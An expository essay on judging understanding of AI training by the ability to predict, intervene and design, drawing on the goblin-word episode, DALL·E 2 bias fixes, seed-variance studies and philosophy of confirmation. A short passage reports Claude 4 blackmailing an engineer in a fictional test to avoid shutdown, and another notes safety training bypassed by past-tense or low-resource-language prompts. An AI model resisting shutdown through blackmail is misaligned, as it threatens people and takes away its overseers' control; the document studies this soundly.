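# Predicting, intervening and designing as tests of scientific understanding, and how they apply to the training of AI systems

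## What it means to understand a training procedure

A scientific theory can let people predict what will happen, intervene to change it, and design something that behaves as they specified in advance. In 2026 a group of machine-learning researchers proposed prediction, intervention and design as measures of how well anyone understands the training of AI systems, the automated process that turns a large body of data into a working model. The proposal bears on what a laboratory should be able to do if it says it understands why its training produced a certain behaviour.

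OpenAI made a claim of this kind in April 2026. Its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the words to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". During training, OpenAI had encouraged the nerdy style with a reward, which is an automated score. When staff compared answers to the same problem, they found that this reward tended to favour answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI thinks the words then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting partly because some of the model's own outputs went back into its training data.

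This explanation names a cause that fits where the words clustered, but it came after the event. If it is right, OpenAI should be able to predict roughly how often a model trained without that reward will mention goblins, lower the rate in a run already under way, and design a reward for playfulness that doesn't encourage creature words. OpenAI did remove the reward and filter creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, to curb mentions of goblins. The post gives no measurements from a model trained with both changes. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, a lower rate in such a model would not show which change mattered.

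### Knowing facts and understanding

People can know that it is raining without knowing much about why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding is harder to acquire and less piecemeal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes the objects of understanding as connections. For example, someone understands why the coffee spilled by linking the spill to the knee that jostled the table. Many philosophers take these connections to be causal or, more broadly, relations of dependence, meaning facts about how one thing would differ if another did. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before, and can anticipate which changes in one part will alter the others.

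Knowing that one thing happened because of another may therefore not be enough for understanding. The philosopher Bradford Skow describes someone who knows that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, but doesn't know how acid turns it red. Skow denies that this person understands the change, while others would grant a little understanding. Similarly, knowing that a reward caused a model's behavior gives little or no understanding until somebody can say how the reward caused it and what would have happened under a different reward.

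The feeling of understanding is also an unreliable sign of understanding. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that each can occur without the other. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how the pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets off the ground, but are often badly wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether abilities like the mechanic's are what understanding consists of or merely accompany knowledge of a correct explanation. Either way, an outsider can observe these abilities, which makes them useful for checking a claim of understanding.

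### Prediction, intervention and design in a heated room

A room with a boiler and a thermostat shows the difference between the three. The thermostat contains a temperature sensor and a switch. The switch starts the boiler when the sensor reads below the temperature on the dial, and stops it when the room has warmed up. These parts and their interactions are the mechanism that keeps the temperature steady. To explain the steady temperature, we would describe the parts and their interactions and state what the temperature depends on.

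Prediction means stating a result before anyone observes it, precisely enough that it could turn out wrong. An example is "With the dial at 20 degrees and frost outside, the room will stay between 19 and 21, and the boiler will run for about a third of each hour," which someone could refute with a thermometer and a clock. "The room will be comfortable tonight" hardly qualifies because "comfortable" is too vague.

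Intervention means changing one factor from outside, with its usual causes cut off, to see what else changes. A thermostat's reading normally depends on the air in the room. Holding an ice cube against the sensor lowers the reading while the room stays warm, so if the boiler then starts, the reading controls the boiler. Observation alone could easily mislead. People indoors wear jumpers on days when the boiler runs a lot, but putting on a jumper in July will not start the boiler. Cold weather causes both the jumpers and the heating. It is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, so that they occur together without one causing the other.

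Design means choosing the desired property first and then constructing a procedure that reliably produces it. For example, a heating engineer might promise that every flat in a new block will stay within one degree of its thermostat setting as long as it is no colder than minus ten outside, and then calculate the boiler size each flat needs from the heat loss through its walls. Keeping one flat warm would not prove much, because the promise covers every flat.

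### How training works

Training a neural network means adjusting a very large collection of numbers, its parameters or weights, until the network does well at a task. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients. The architecture is a formula, f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output through a chain of simple operations; θ stands for all the parameters together. The data are examples of inputs with the outputs that the network should give. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the right output is the piece of text that comes next. The loss, L(θ), is a single number that measures how badly the network fits the data. Last comes the learning rule, which changes the parameters so as to reduce the loss. Its basic form is gradient descent:

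θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t is the step number. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The rule moves each parameter a short way downhill, and the learning rate η determines how far.

A network with one parameter, θ, illustrates the rule. Its output is θ times x, and its training data is a single example in which the input 2 should give 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)². If θ starts at 1, the network outputs 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises θ by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The second step raises θ to 2.28, and the loss falls to about 2.07. After enough steps θ settles very close to 3, which is predictable from the start because 3 times 2 is 6.

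A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, from the initial parameters to the finished model. Large models have billions of parameters, which begin at random values, and each training step uses only a small batch of the data, usually in shuffled order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs of the same procedure with different seeds produce different networks. During a run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can later see how its parameters, internal structure and behaviour changed. Researchers call that whole course of change the training dynamics.

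Developers usually train models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then trains it with a narrower objective or on narrower data, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The Nerdy reward was used at this stage.

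Training is an unusual object of science because the people who train a network wrote its law of motion themselves, whereas biologists and economists have to infer the laws of their systems from observation. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can also record every weight, gradient, loss value and activation (the intermediate values a network computes to produce an output). They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. The parameters interact in nonlinear ways, each step starts from wherever the last one ended, small choices such as the learning rate have subtle effects, and nobody has a simple description of what is in the data. So although the result is easy to see from the equation for one parameter, the equation reveals very little about the result for billions of them. Simon and colleagues concede that practitioners still train networks with methods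 found largely by trial and error. OpenAI had chosen the Nerdy reward itself and could inspect everything the reward had scored. But it first saw the goblins clearly in November 2025, after GPT-5.1, and connected them to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, some months later.

### The three abilities as measures of progress

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, start from this gap between what researchers can record and what they can foresee. They argue that researchers mostly treat a finished model as a fixed object and ask why it gave a certain answer to a certain input. Biderman, Khan and colleagues want to know why the model developed that behaviour, so they treat it as a snapshot of the training process. Since a theory of that process can't be scored on a benchmark as a model can, they suggest judging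 it by what researchers become able to do.

Their first ability is predicting training, which means working out from the training setup what some property of the model will be, either during the run or, better, before it starts. In OpenAI's case, this would have meant seeing from the reward and the data, before GPT-5.1 launched, that the model would use creature words more often. Intervening on training means recognising that a run is heading towards an undesirable result and redirecting it before it ends. For example, developers could rebalance the data if early checkpoints show a bias taking hold, or change what the model sees next if it is starting to memorise sensitive text. Designing training means choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

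"Intervening" has a more practical sense here than in the ice cube example, where the purpose was to find out what depends on what. Biderman and colleagues mean correcting the course of training. Such a correction still relies on the experiment, because an engineer who alters the data halfway through a run assumes that the data themselves, not something that merely accompanies them, cause the bias.

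Biderman and colleagues argue that each ability is harder than the one before because it requires everything the earlier one did and more. Predicting requires reliable regularities. Intervening in a run also requires an understanding of how training unfolds over time. Designing further requires a correct view of which behaviours are stable enough to aim for, because no recipe can guarantee a behaviour that appears under one seed and disappears under another. The ranking rests on this argument, and they offer no experiment to support it.

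Biderman and colleagues treat the abilities to predict, intervene and design as necessary signs of understanding, but not sufficient ones. A theory that yields no predictions and guides no interventions hardly counts as a theory. But someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it, or find a working recipe by searching through enough configurations. Biderman and colleagues want a theory that explains why training produces the behaviours it does, and they would use these abilities to recognise progress towards one. Each ability is also useful in the meantime. A reliable forecast, for instance, can save the cost of a failed run.

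### Repairing models after training

Biderman and colleagues criticize a habit they call "fix it in post", after the film-making phrase for leaving mistakes on the set for editors to correct. They say that AI developers train large models on huge, lightly curated datasets and, when a model misbehaves, ask what further fine-tuning or filtering would suppress the problem. Such repairs tend to be brittle. They cite findings that further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and that users can get round it by putting a question in the past tense or in a language with few written resources.

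One of their examples is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI opened to a limited group in April 2022. For prompts such as "CEO" it produced mostly white men. That July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a remedy, a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender. In the company's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't say what the technique was, but users found out by entering unfinished prompts. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that OpenAI modified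 "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population. Offert and Phan's *A Sign That Spells* (2022), which describes a similar experiment by the Twitter user Andy Baio, concludes that OpenAI had corrected the user's input and left the model unchanged.

The repair worked by OpenAI's own measure, without any explanation of why the model drew white men. Adding words to a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so Biderman and colleagues have good reason to say that the underlying bias remained. They compare this case to Google Photos, which had labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed attempts to fix the problem, Google turned off the recognition of primates altogether.

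But OpenAI had also looked at DALL·E 2's training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering the data could amplify biases. Models trained on the filtered images sometimes produced more men and fewer women than models trained on the original set. OpenAI developed a technique to offset this effect. The finding links a change in the data to a change in behaviour, which is the sort of knowledge Biderman and colleagues ask for.

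Researchers working on a model after pretraining can also look for causes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that Claude 4 would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. The behaviour might have carried over from other parts of training. Or the safety training, nearly all of it ordinary chat, might not have covered situations in which the model acts through software tools, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

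Kutasov and colleagues tested these ideas by varying the training data. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very like those in the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate dropped to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. The results fit that conclusion but don't quite prove it, because stories about good AIs might lower the rate whatever had raised it. The researchers also argue against the two rival explanations on the grounds that misbehaviour kept falling during later reinforcement learning, even in the runs without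 the new data, where either explanation would lead us to expect a rise.

They also warn that training directly on a test may remove the tested behavior without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from the training examples it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never been trained on those examples.

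## Stating the claim before testing it

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples close to its own blackmail test. After that, the claim "we know how to train this misbehaviour away" was true of the test but false of situations far from it. Nobody can check such a claim until the people making it have specified six things: the property it concerns, the training runs it covers, the level at which it describes the model, what stays the same when they change something, the baseline they have to beat, and the result that would prove them wrong. They should specify these before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever version came out true.

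### The property

"Performance" and "bias" each cover several properties that can behave differently. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained extra copies of Pythia, a family of open language models, so that each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters had ten versions trained from different random seeds. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same whatever the seed, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. Anyone who claims to know how a model will perform therefore has to say whether they mean its average score or its individual answers.

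Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, found a sharper contrast among 25 copies of Google's language model BERT, trained with different seeds. They added a small classifier to each copy and tested how well it identified whom a pronoun refers to. They also measured gender bias, as the correlation between a copy's tendency to link pronouns to occupations and the real balance of men and women in those occupations. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

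A wide range of results can also come from a poor test. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation on their bias tests and suspected that the tests were at fault, perhaps because they were too small or contained poor questions. Measuring each model several times helps separate real differences between models from measurement error. Sellam and colleagues trained five classifiers on top of each copy of BERT and found that the pretraining seed accounted for a large part of the variation in bias.

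### The runs

Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, meaning one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most published work tests an artifact and draws conclusions about the procedure, which can mislead. For example, Sellam and colleagues tried to reduce bias in copies of BERT by continuing to train each copy on text with randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. But the treated copies ranged from 0.0 to 0.4 and the untreated ones from 0.1 to 0.7, so a researcher with one model of each kind, from different seeds, could have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

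Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds treats the differences between them as noise. That suits a claim about what a procedure usually does, but not a claim that it reliably avoids some harm, which one bad run in ten might refute. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs at the largest model size were outliers, with sudden spikes in the loss. Researchers should decide beforehand whether such runs count, since otherwise they could discard the ones that spoil the result.

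The claim also has to name the model sizes, data and languages it covers. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers generalize about language models from ones trained on text that is often at least 90% English, even though models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility. A finding has results reproducibility if repeating the method, with a new seed or a fresh implementation, gives similar numbers, and inferential reproducibility if the conclusion still holds after a change of set-up. Results from twenty-five seeds of BERT are evidence about results reproducibility, but they can't show whether swapping pronouns would help a model with another architecture, or one trained on Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns to swap.

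### The level of description

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, borrow three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level covers what a computation is for, and the algorithmic level covers its steps and the information it represents. The implementation level covers how hardware carries out those steps, which for a neural network means multiplying matrices of weights. They warn that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while getting its steps wrong, so someone who claims to know the algorithm has to check the intermediate activations too.

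Much of the research into networks' algorithms concerns circuits, groups of network components that together perform an identifiable computation. The components are often attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows one circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit's task is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name. In the smallest model, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. When heads stopped performing a function like this, others took over. The three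 steps stayed the same and reappeared in the larger models with small differences.

Tigges and colleagues had only one run at each size, so they tested whether the algorithm persists across checkpoints and sizes, but not across seeds. They also expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions. Some of the turnover in their circuits may come from the tool used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which the same tool returned substantially different circuits between runs on the same dataset.

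Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did vary the model's seed. They trained 50 copies each of small language models with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of the somewhat larger GPT-2 small. They matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar on the same prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and only about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than their neighbours. The residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, varied much less between copies. Weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small, made the heads considerably more stable, so the right level of description depends partly on how the developers trained the model.

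The timing of events in training seems to vary less than their location. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed of the 14-million-parameter Pythia.

Tools for finding features also depend on a random seed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, each active only occasionally, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Two of them shared 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, and 42% on a small Pythia model. Across nine seeds on the Pythia model,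 about 35% of the features appeared in only one. These results show that no single list of features can be treated as the complete list the model uses. They don't show that models differ between training runs, because each comparison used one fixed model. An older autoencoder design gave more consistent results, so the problem also depends on the tool.

On this evidence, researchers can theorise about a model's average accuracy, about when simple abilities and the attention heads behind them appear, and probably about the algorithm for a simple task. A claim such as "Head 6 in layer 4 moves names" describes only one model, for part of its training. Individual answers are also too unstable to predict, though a theory might predict how often an answer occurs across seeds. Biderman and colleagues likewise want researchers to describe mechanisms at a level that stays invariant, but they cite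 cases in which even the high-level mechanism differed between runs. Anyone who proposes a level of description therefore has to check that it is stable for the behaviour in question.

### What stays the same

Suppose OpenAI wanted to know which training examples caused GPT-5.1 to mention goblins. Researchers call this problem data attribution. To say that an example caused something, we have to imagine training without it, and the answer depends on what else we imagine changing.

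One option is to reshuffle the data and train again from new initial parameters. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took this approach with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they then fitted a formula to predict the result from the list of training images used:

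predicted result = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every image i in the training set

Here θᵢ is the estimated effect of including image i. The predictions correlated with the actual average results at above 0.99. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images was enough to make the classifier misclassify the test image. But the formula describes the average of many possible models rather than a specific one, as Ilyas and colleagues state.

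The other option is to keep the initial parameters and the order of the data the same. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the data and 0 if it isn't. They work backwards through every step of the run to calculate how a slight change in each weight would alter the final result, then extrapolate linearly to predict the effect of removing the example. To check their predictions, they removed a random 1% of the data and retrained. Predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters. The predictions got worse when they removed as much as 20%, because the true relationship is curved.

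Ilyas and Engstrom explain the difference between the two problems by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

A better method can shrink only the first part. The second comes from differences between random runs, which the data don't determine. If we hold the run fixed, however, the variance is zero.

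The two questions can have very different answers, because data that come later in training have more influence on the model. Suppose a training example raises the goblin rate by 3 points if it falls in the last tenth of training and otherwise does nothing. If it fell there in the actual run, removing it from that run would lower the rate by 3 points. In reshuffled runs it would fall there only one time in ten, so removing it would lower the rate by 0.3 points on average. Someone investigating GPT-5.1 wants the first number, and someone cleaning the data for the next model wants the second. Averaging the fixed-run answer over many seeds gives the reshuffled answer, but the answer for a single run can't be recovered from that average. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two in published work.

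### The baseline and the failing result

A success is weak evidence of understanding if a method that doesn't rely on understanding does just as well. Ilyas and Engstrom's result of 0.96 is impressive partly because earlier methods reached only about 0.25 on the same task. For claims about a network's internals, an untrained network is a good baseline. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders and another popular technique produced plausible interpretations of networks with random parameters. A plausible interpretation of a trained network is therefore weak evidence that it describes something the network learned.

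A single model makes a poor baseline. The original BERT beat all 25 copies trained by Sellam and colleagues on one benchmark and did worse than them on another. With only one original, nobody can tell how much of this came from luck and how much from small differences in training.

The last choice is which result would count as failure. Nguyen observes that AI researchers mostly look for improvements to something that already works, and seldom set out to confirm or refute a prediction. To make a prediction refutable, they have to state the direction and size of the effect and say which sources of chance they will allow for. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 copies of BERT on the swapped pronouns from the start. Average bias was 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the later treatment. To check whether the difference could be luck, they repeatedly drew random samples of their seeds and of the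 60 occupations in the test. The advantage vanished in 13% of the samples, so they didn't claim an improvement. When they resampled only the seeds, it vanished in 0.5%, which would have looked like strong evidence.

### A worked example

Take the claim "We understand why our models mention goblins: we rewarded a nerdy style." With invented numbers, a testable version might look like this:

| Choice | What the claim now states |
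|---|---|
| Property | The percentage of answers to 10,000 fixed prompts that contain a word from a fixed list of creatures |
| Runs | Fine-tuning runs from one pretrained checkpoint, with new seeds, tested in English |
| Level | The behaviour of the finished model, with no claim about heads or features |
| What stays the same | The data, the other rewards and the number of steps |
| Baseline | Runs that keep the nerdy reward |
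| Failure | Runs without the reward show no statistically significant fall, in an experiment able to detect a fall of 2 points |

The number of runs needed in each arm (with the reward and without it) is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If σ and δ are both 2 points, n is 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, or about 16 runs per arm and 32 in all. A t test, which allows for having to estimate σ from the same runs, needs 17 per arm. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 63.

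With a single run in each arm, a fall of 2 points or more would occur by chance about 24% of the time even if the reward had no effect. Asking each model more questions would make its score more precise but wouldn't reduce the real differences between models.

Pairing can reduce the number of runs an experiment needs. Sellam and colleagues compared each treated copy of BERT with the same copy before treatment, which removes much of the variation between seeds. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.5, the formula would give 8 pairs, or 10 with the allowance for the t test. Pairing probably helps less when the change comes early in training, because the two runs then have longer to diverge.

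### When only one large run is affordable

A developer who can afford only one large run can repeat the procedure at smaller sizes, measure how much the results vary, and publish a predicted range before the large run. If the small runs suggest a goblin rate of 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 95% of large runs should land between 6% and 14%. A result of 20% would be strong evidence against the claim, while 11% would support it only a little, because a range that wide is easy to hit. The range is also reliable only if large runs vary the way small ones do. Van der Wal and colleagues found that trends in small models' internal representations matched those in larger ones, but both of their outlier runs were at the largest size they trained.

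A developer can also repeat only the end of the run, by starting several branches from one checkpoint with different seeds. Sellam and colleagues' pronoun treatment took 50,000 steps on top of 2 million, so each branch added only 2.5% to the length of training. Branches can show what a late change does to this model, but not whether a model from a different pretraining run would respond the same way. A developer also can't treat the checkpoints of one run as separate runs, since they share a seed and history.

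The developer can also limit the claim to the model it has already trained and use fixed-run attribution. Ilyas and Engstrom's method takes three to five times as much compute as training the model for each behaviour it explains, so applying it to a whole pretraining run would take more compute than training a second model. It is more practical for a short fine-tuning stage, which is how they used it on their largest model.

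## What a successful prediction shows about a theory

A wide forecast, such as a goblin rate of 6% to 14%, gives a theory little support because it rules out so little. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory forbids some outcomes, and that we test it by looking for them. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that he thought Marxists and Freudians could adjust their explanations to fit anything that happened. By contrast, Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse could have measured a different amount.

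How much a successful prediction favours a theory also depends on how strongly the theory's rivals expected the same result. "The sun will rise tomorrow" rules out many outcomes, but astronomers and astrologers both expect the sunrise, so a correct prediction of it doesn't favour astronomy over astrology.

### How much support a correct prediction gives

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, turns this into arithmetic:

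odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the theory is true ÷ probability of the result if a rival is true)

Suppose a theory starts with a probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. A predicted result has a probability of 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if one of its rivals is true. When the result occurs, the odds become 9 to 4, and the theory's probability rises to about 0.69. If the result's probability under the rivals had been 0.6, the odds would have become only 1.5 to 4, or a probability of about 0.27.

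A failed prediction also counts more against a theory if the prediction was bold. If the predicted result has a probability of 0.1 under the rival theories, a failure lowers the theory's probability from 0.2 to about 0.03. If the result has a probability of 0.6 under the rivals, a failure lowers it to about 0.06.

The figure for the rivals is an average, which can hide one that did well. Suppose a close rival starts at 0.1 and gives the result a probability of 0.8, while all the others, which together start at 0.7, give it a probability of 0. The average is still 0.1, so the theory rises to 0.69 as before. But the close rival also rises, from 0.1 to 0.31. The theory was twice as probable as this rival before the test and is now 2.25 times as probable, so the test has hardly helped us choose between them. We also can't assign a probability to a rival that nobody has thought of, so the accuracy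 of the 0.69 depends on how complete the list of rivals is.

### Darwin's moth

In 1862 Charles Darwin examined *Angraecum sesquipedale*, an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He reasoned that something must pollinate the orchid and that only an insect with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar could, so he predicted that Madagascar had such a moth. Naturalists found it more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues use the case to show that a theory can make good predictions without precise equations.

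Without Darwin's reasoning, hardly anyone would have expected a moth with a tongue that long, so the discovery strongly supported his account of how the orchid reproduces. It gave less support to his theory of natural selection, because someone who believed that a creator had made flowers and insects to fit each other would have expected the same moth.

Darwin's prediction was also easier to confirm than to refute. A single moth could prove him right, but a failed search might only mean that people had looked in the wrong place. He set no deadline after which he would admit that he was wrong.

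### Predicting a fact or fitting it afterwards

Suppose naturalists had already collected the moth, and Darwin had devised his account to explain it. Philosophers call this accommodation, which means building a theory to fit a known fact. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether an accommodated fact supports a theory less than a predicted one.

William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason is what makes the hypothesis stronger. If the hypothesis was only a guess, he thought, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.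 Bayes's rule seems to support Keynes's view, since it has no term for when a theory was proposed.

Some philosophers have denied that a fact can support a theory at all if the theory was built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such a fact never had a chance to refute the theory. Colin Howson gave a counterexample in which we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back. If 600 are black, we will conclude that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support that hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

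Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger of accommodation lies in how people do it. Data contain random error, and a theory that fits the data too closely also fits the error, which is called overfitting. Suppose a quantity is 1 on the first day and rises by 1 each day, but our instrument is always off by 0.2 and reads 1.2, 1.8, 3.2 and 3.8 on the first four days. A cubic curve can pass through all four readings, while the best straight line misses them by up to 0.24. On the fifth day the true value is 5, but the line predicts 4.8 and the cubic predicts 2.0.

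If a theorist has seen all the data, we may worry that she has overfitted them, as the cubic does. If she correctly predicts readings that she didn't use, she probably hasn't. Hitchcock and Sober therefore treat a correct prediction as evidence that the theorist struck a sensible balance between simplicity and fit. They give prediction no special weight beyond this, because a theorist who guards against overfitting in another way, such as penalising every extra parameter, can safely fit a theory to data she has already seen.

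John Worrall replies that even this gives too much weight to the theorist's history. In his view, support depends on the logical relation between the theory and the evidence, and in particular on whether the theory leaves open a number that has to be set from that evidence. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the claim that sodium light has this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to think that light is a wave. A pattern that follows from the wave theory with no number left to adjust supports the theory itself, even if physicists had known about the pattern for years. Worrall could point out that the cubic has four adjustable numbers for four readings, which anyone can see without knowing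 when it was drawn.

Worrall's reply is convincing if readers know everything the theorist did, but they seldom do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. If researchers test 100 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about five significant correlations by luck. Someone who reads only about those five can't tell that the researchers tested 95 other pairs. A prediction made beforehand rules out this kind of selection, so knowing that it came first is useful evidence for outsiders, even if it adds nothing for a reader who knows everything the theorist did. *State of the field*, a review of why novel prediction matters, considers a scientist who pretends to have predicted data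 that she had already gathered. We regard this as a kind of fraud, which makes sense if people rely on her claim when they judge her theory.

An outsider assessing a company's account of its own training is in much the same position. OpenAI's staff could have considered dozens of causes for the goblins before settling on the Nerdy reward. If they did, the fit between that reward and the data would be less impressive than it looks. A correct forecast about a new training run would not have this problem.

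### Whether explaining and predicting are the same

In 1948, the philosopher Carl Hempel and his coauthor Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same structure. In both, we derive an event from general laws and a description of the circumstances. The derivation explains the event if it has already happened and predicts it if it hasn't. If they were right, a theory that reliably predicted how AI models turn out would also explain why they turn out that way.

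A flagpole is the best-known counterexample. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a pole 10 metres high casts a shadow 17.3 metres long. We can derive the shadow's length from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this explains why the shadow is that long. But we can equally well derive the height from the shadow. That derivation gives the right answer but doesn't explain the pole's height, which its makers determined.

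Similarly, a sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because a confounder, falling air pressure, causes both. A defender of Hempel might answer that no real law connects barometers with storms, since barometers sometimes break. That answer doesn't help with the flagpole, because given the sun's angle, we can calculate the height exactly from the shadow's length, or the length from the height.

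Some explanations would not have allowed a prediction. Michael Scriven's example was paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but a doctor who predicted paresis for a patient with untreated syphilis would probably have been wrong. Hempel regarded such explanations as incomplete and continued to defend the claim that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every good prediction explains.

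Statisticians face the same distinction when they choose a model. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that researchers in many fields build statistical models almost entirely for causal explanation and assume that a model which explains well must also predict well. That assumption can fail. Suppose a factor raises an outcome by 1 unit, but the data are so noisy that our estimate of the effect has a standard error of 2. Including the factor adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error of a prediction, while leaving it out adds only 1² = 1. The model that omits a real cause predicts better, so choosing between the models by their predictions would select the worse explanation.

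### A network that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

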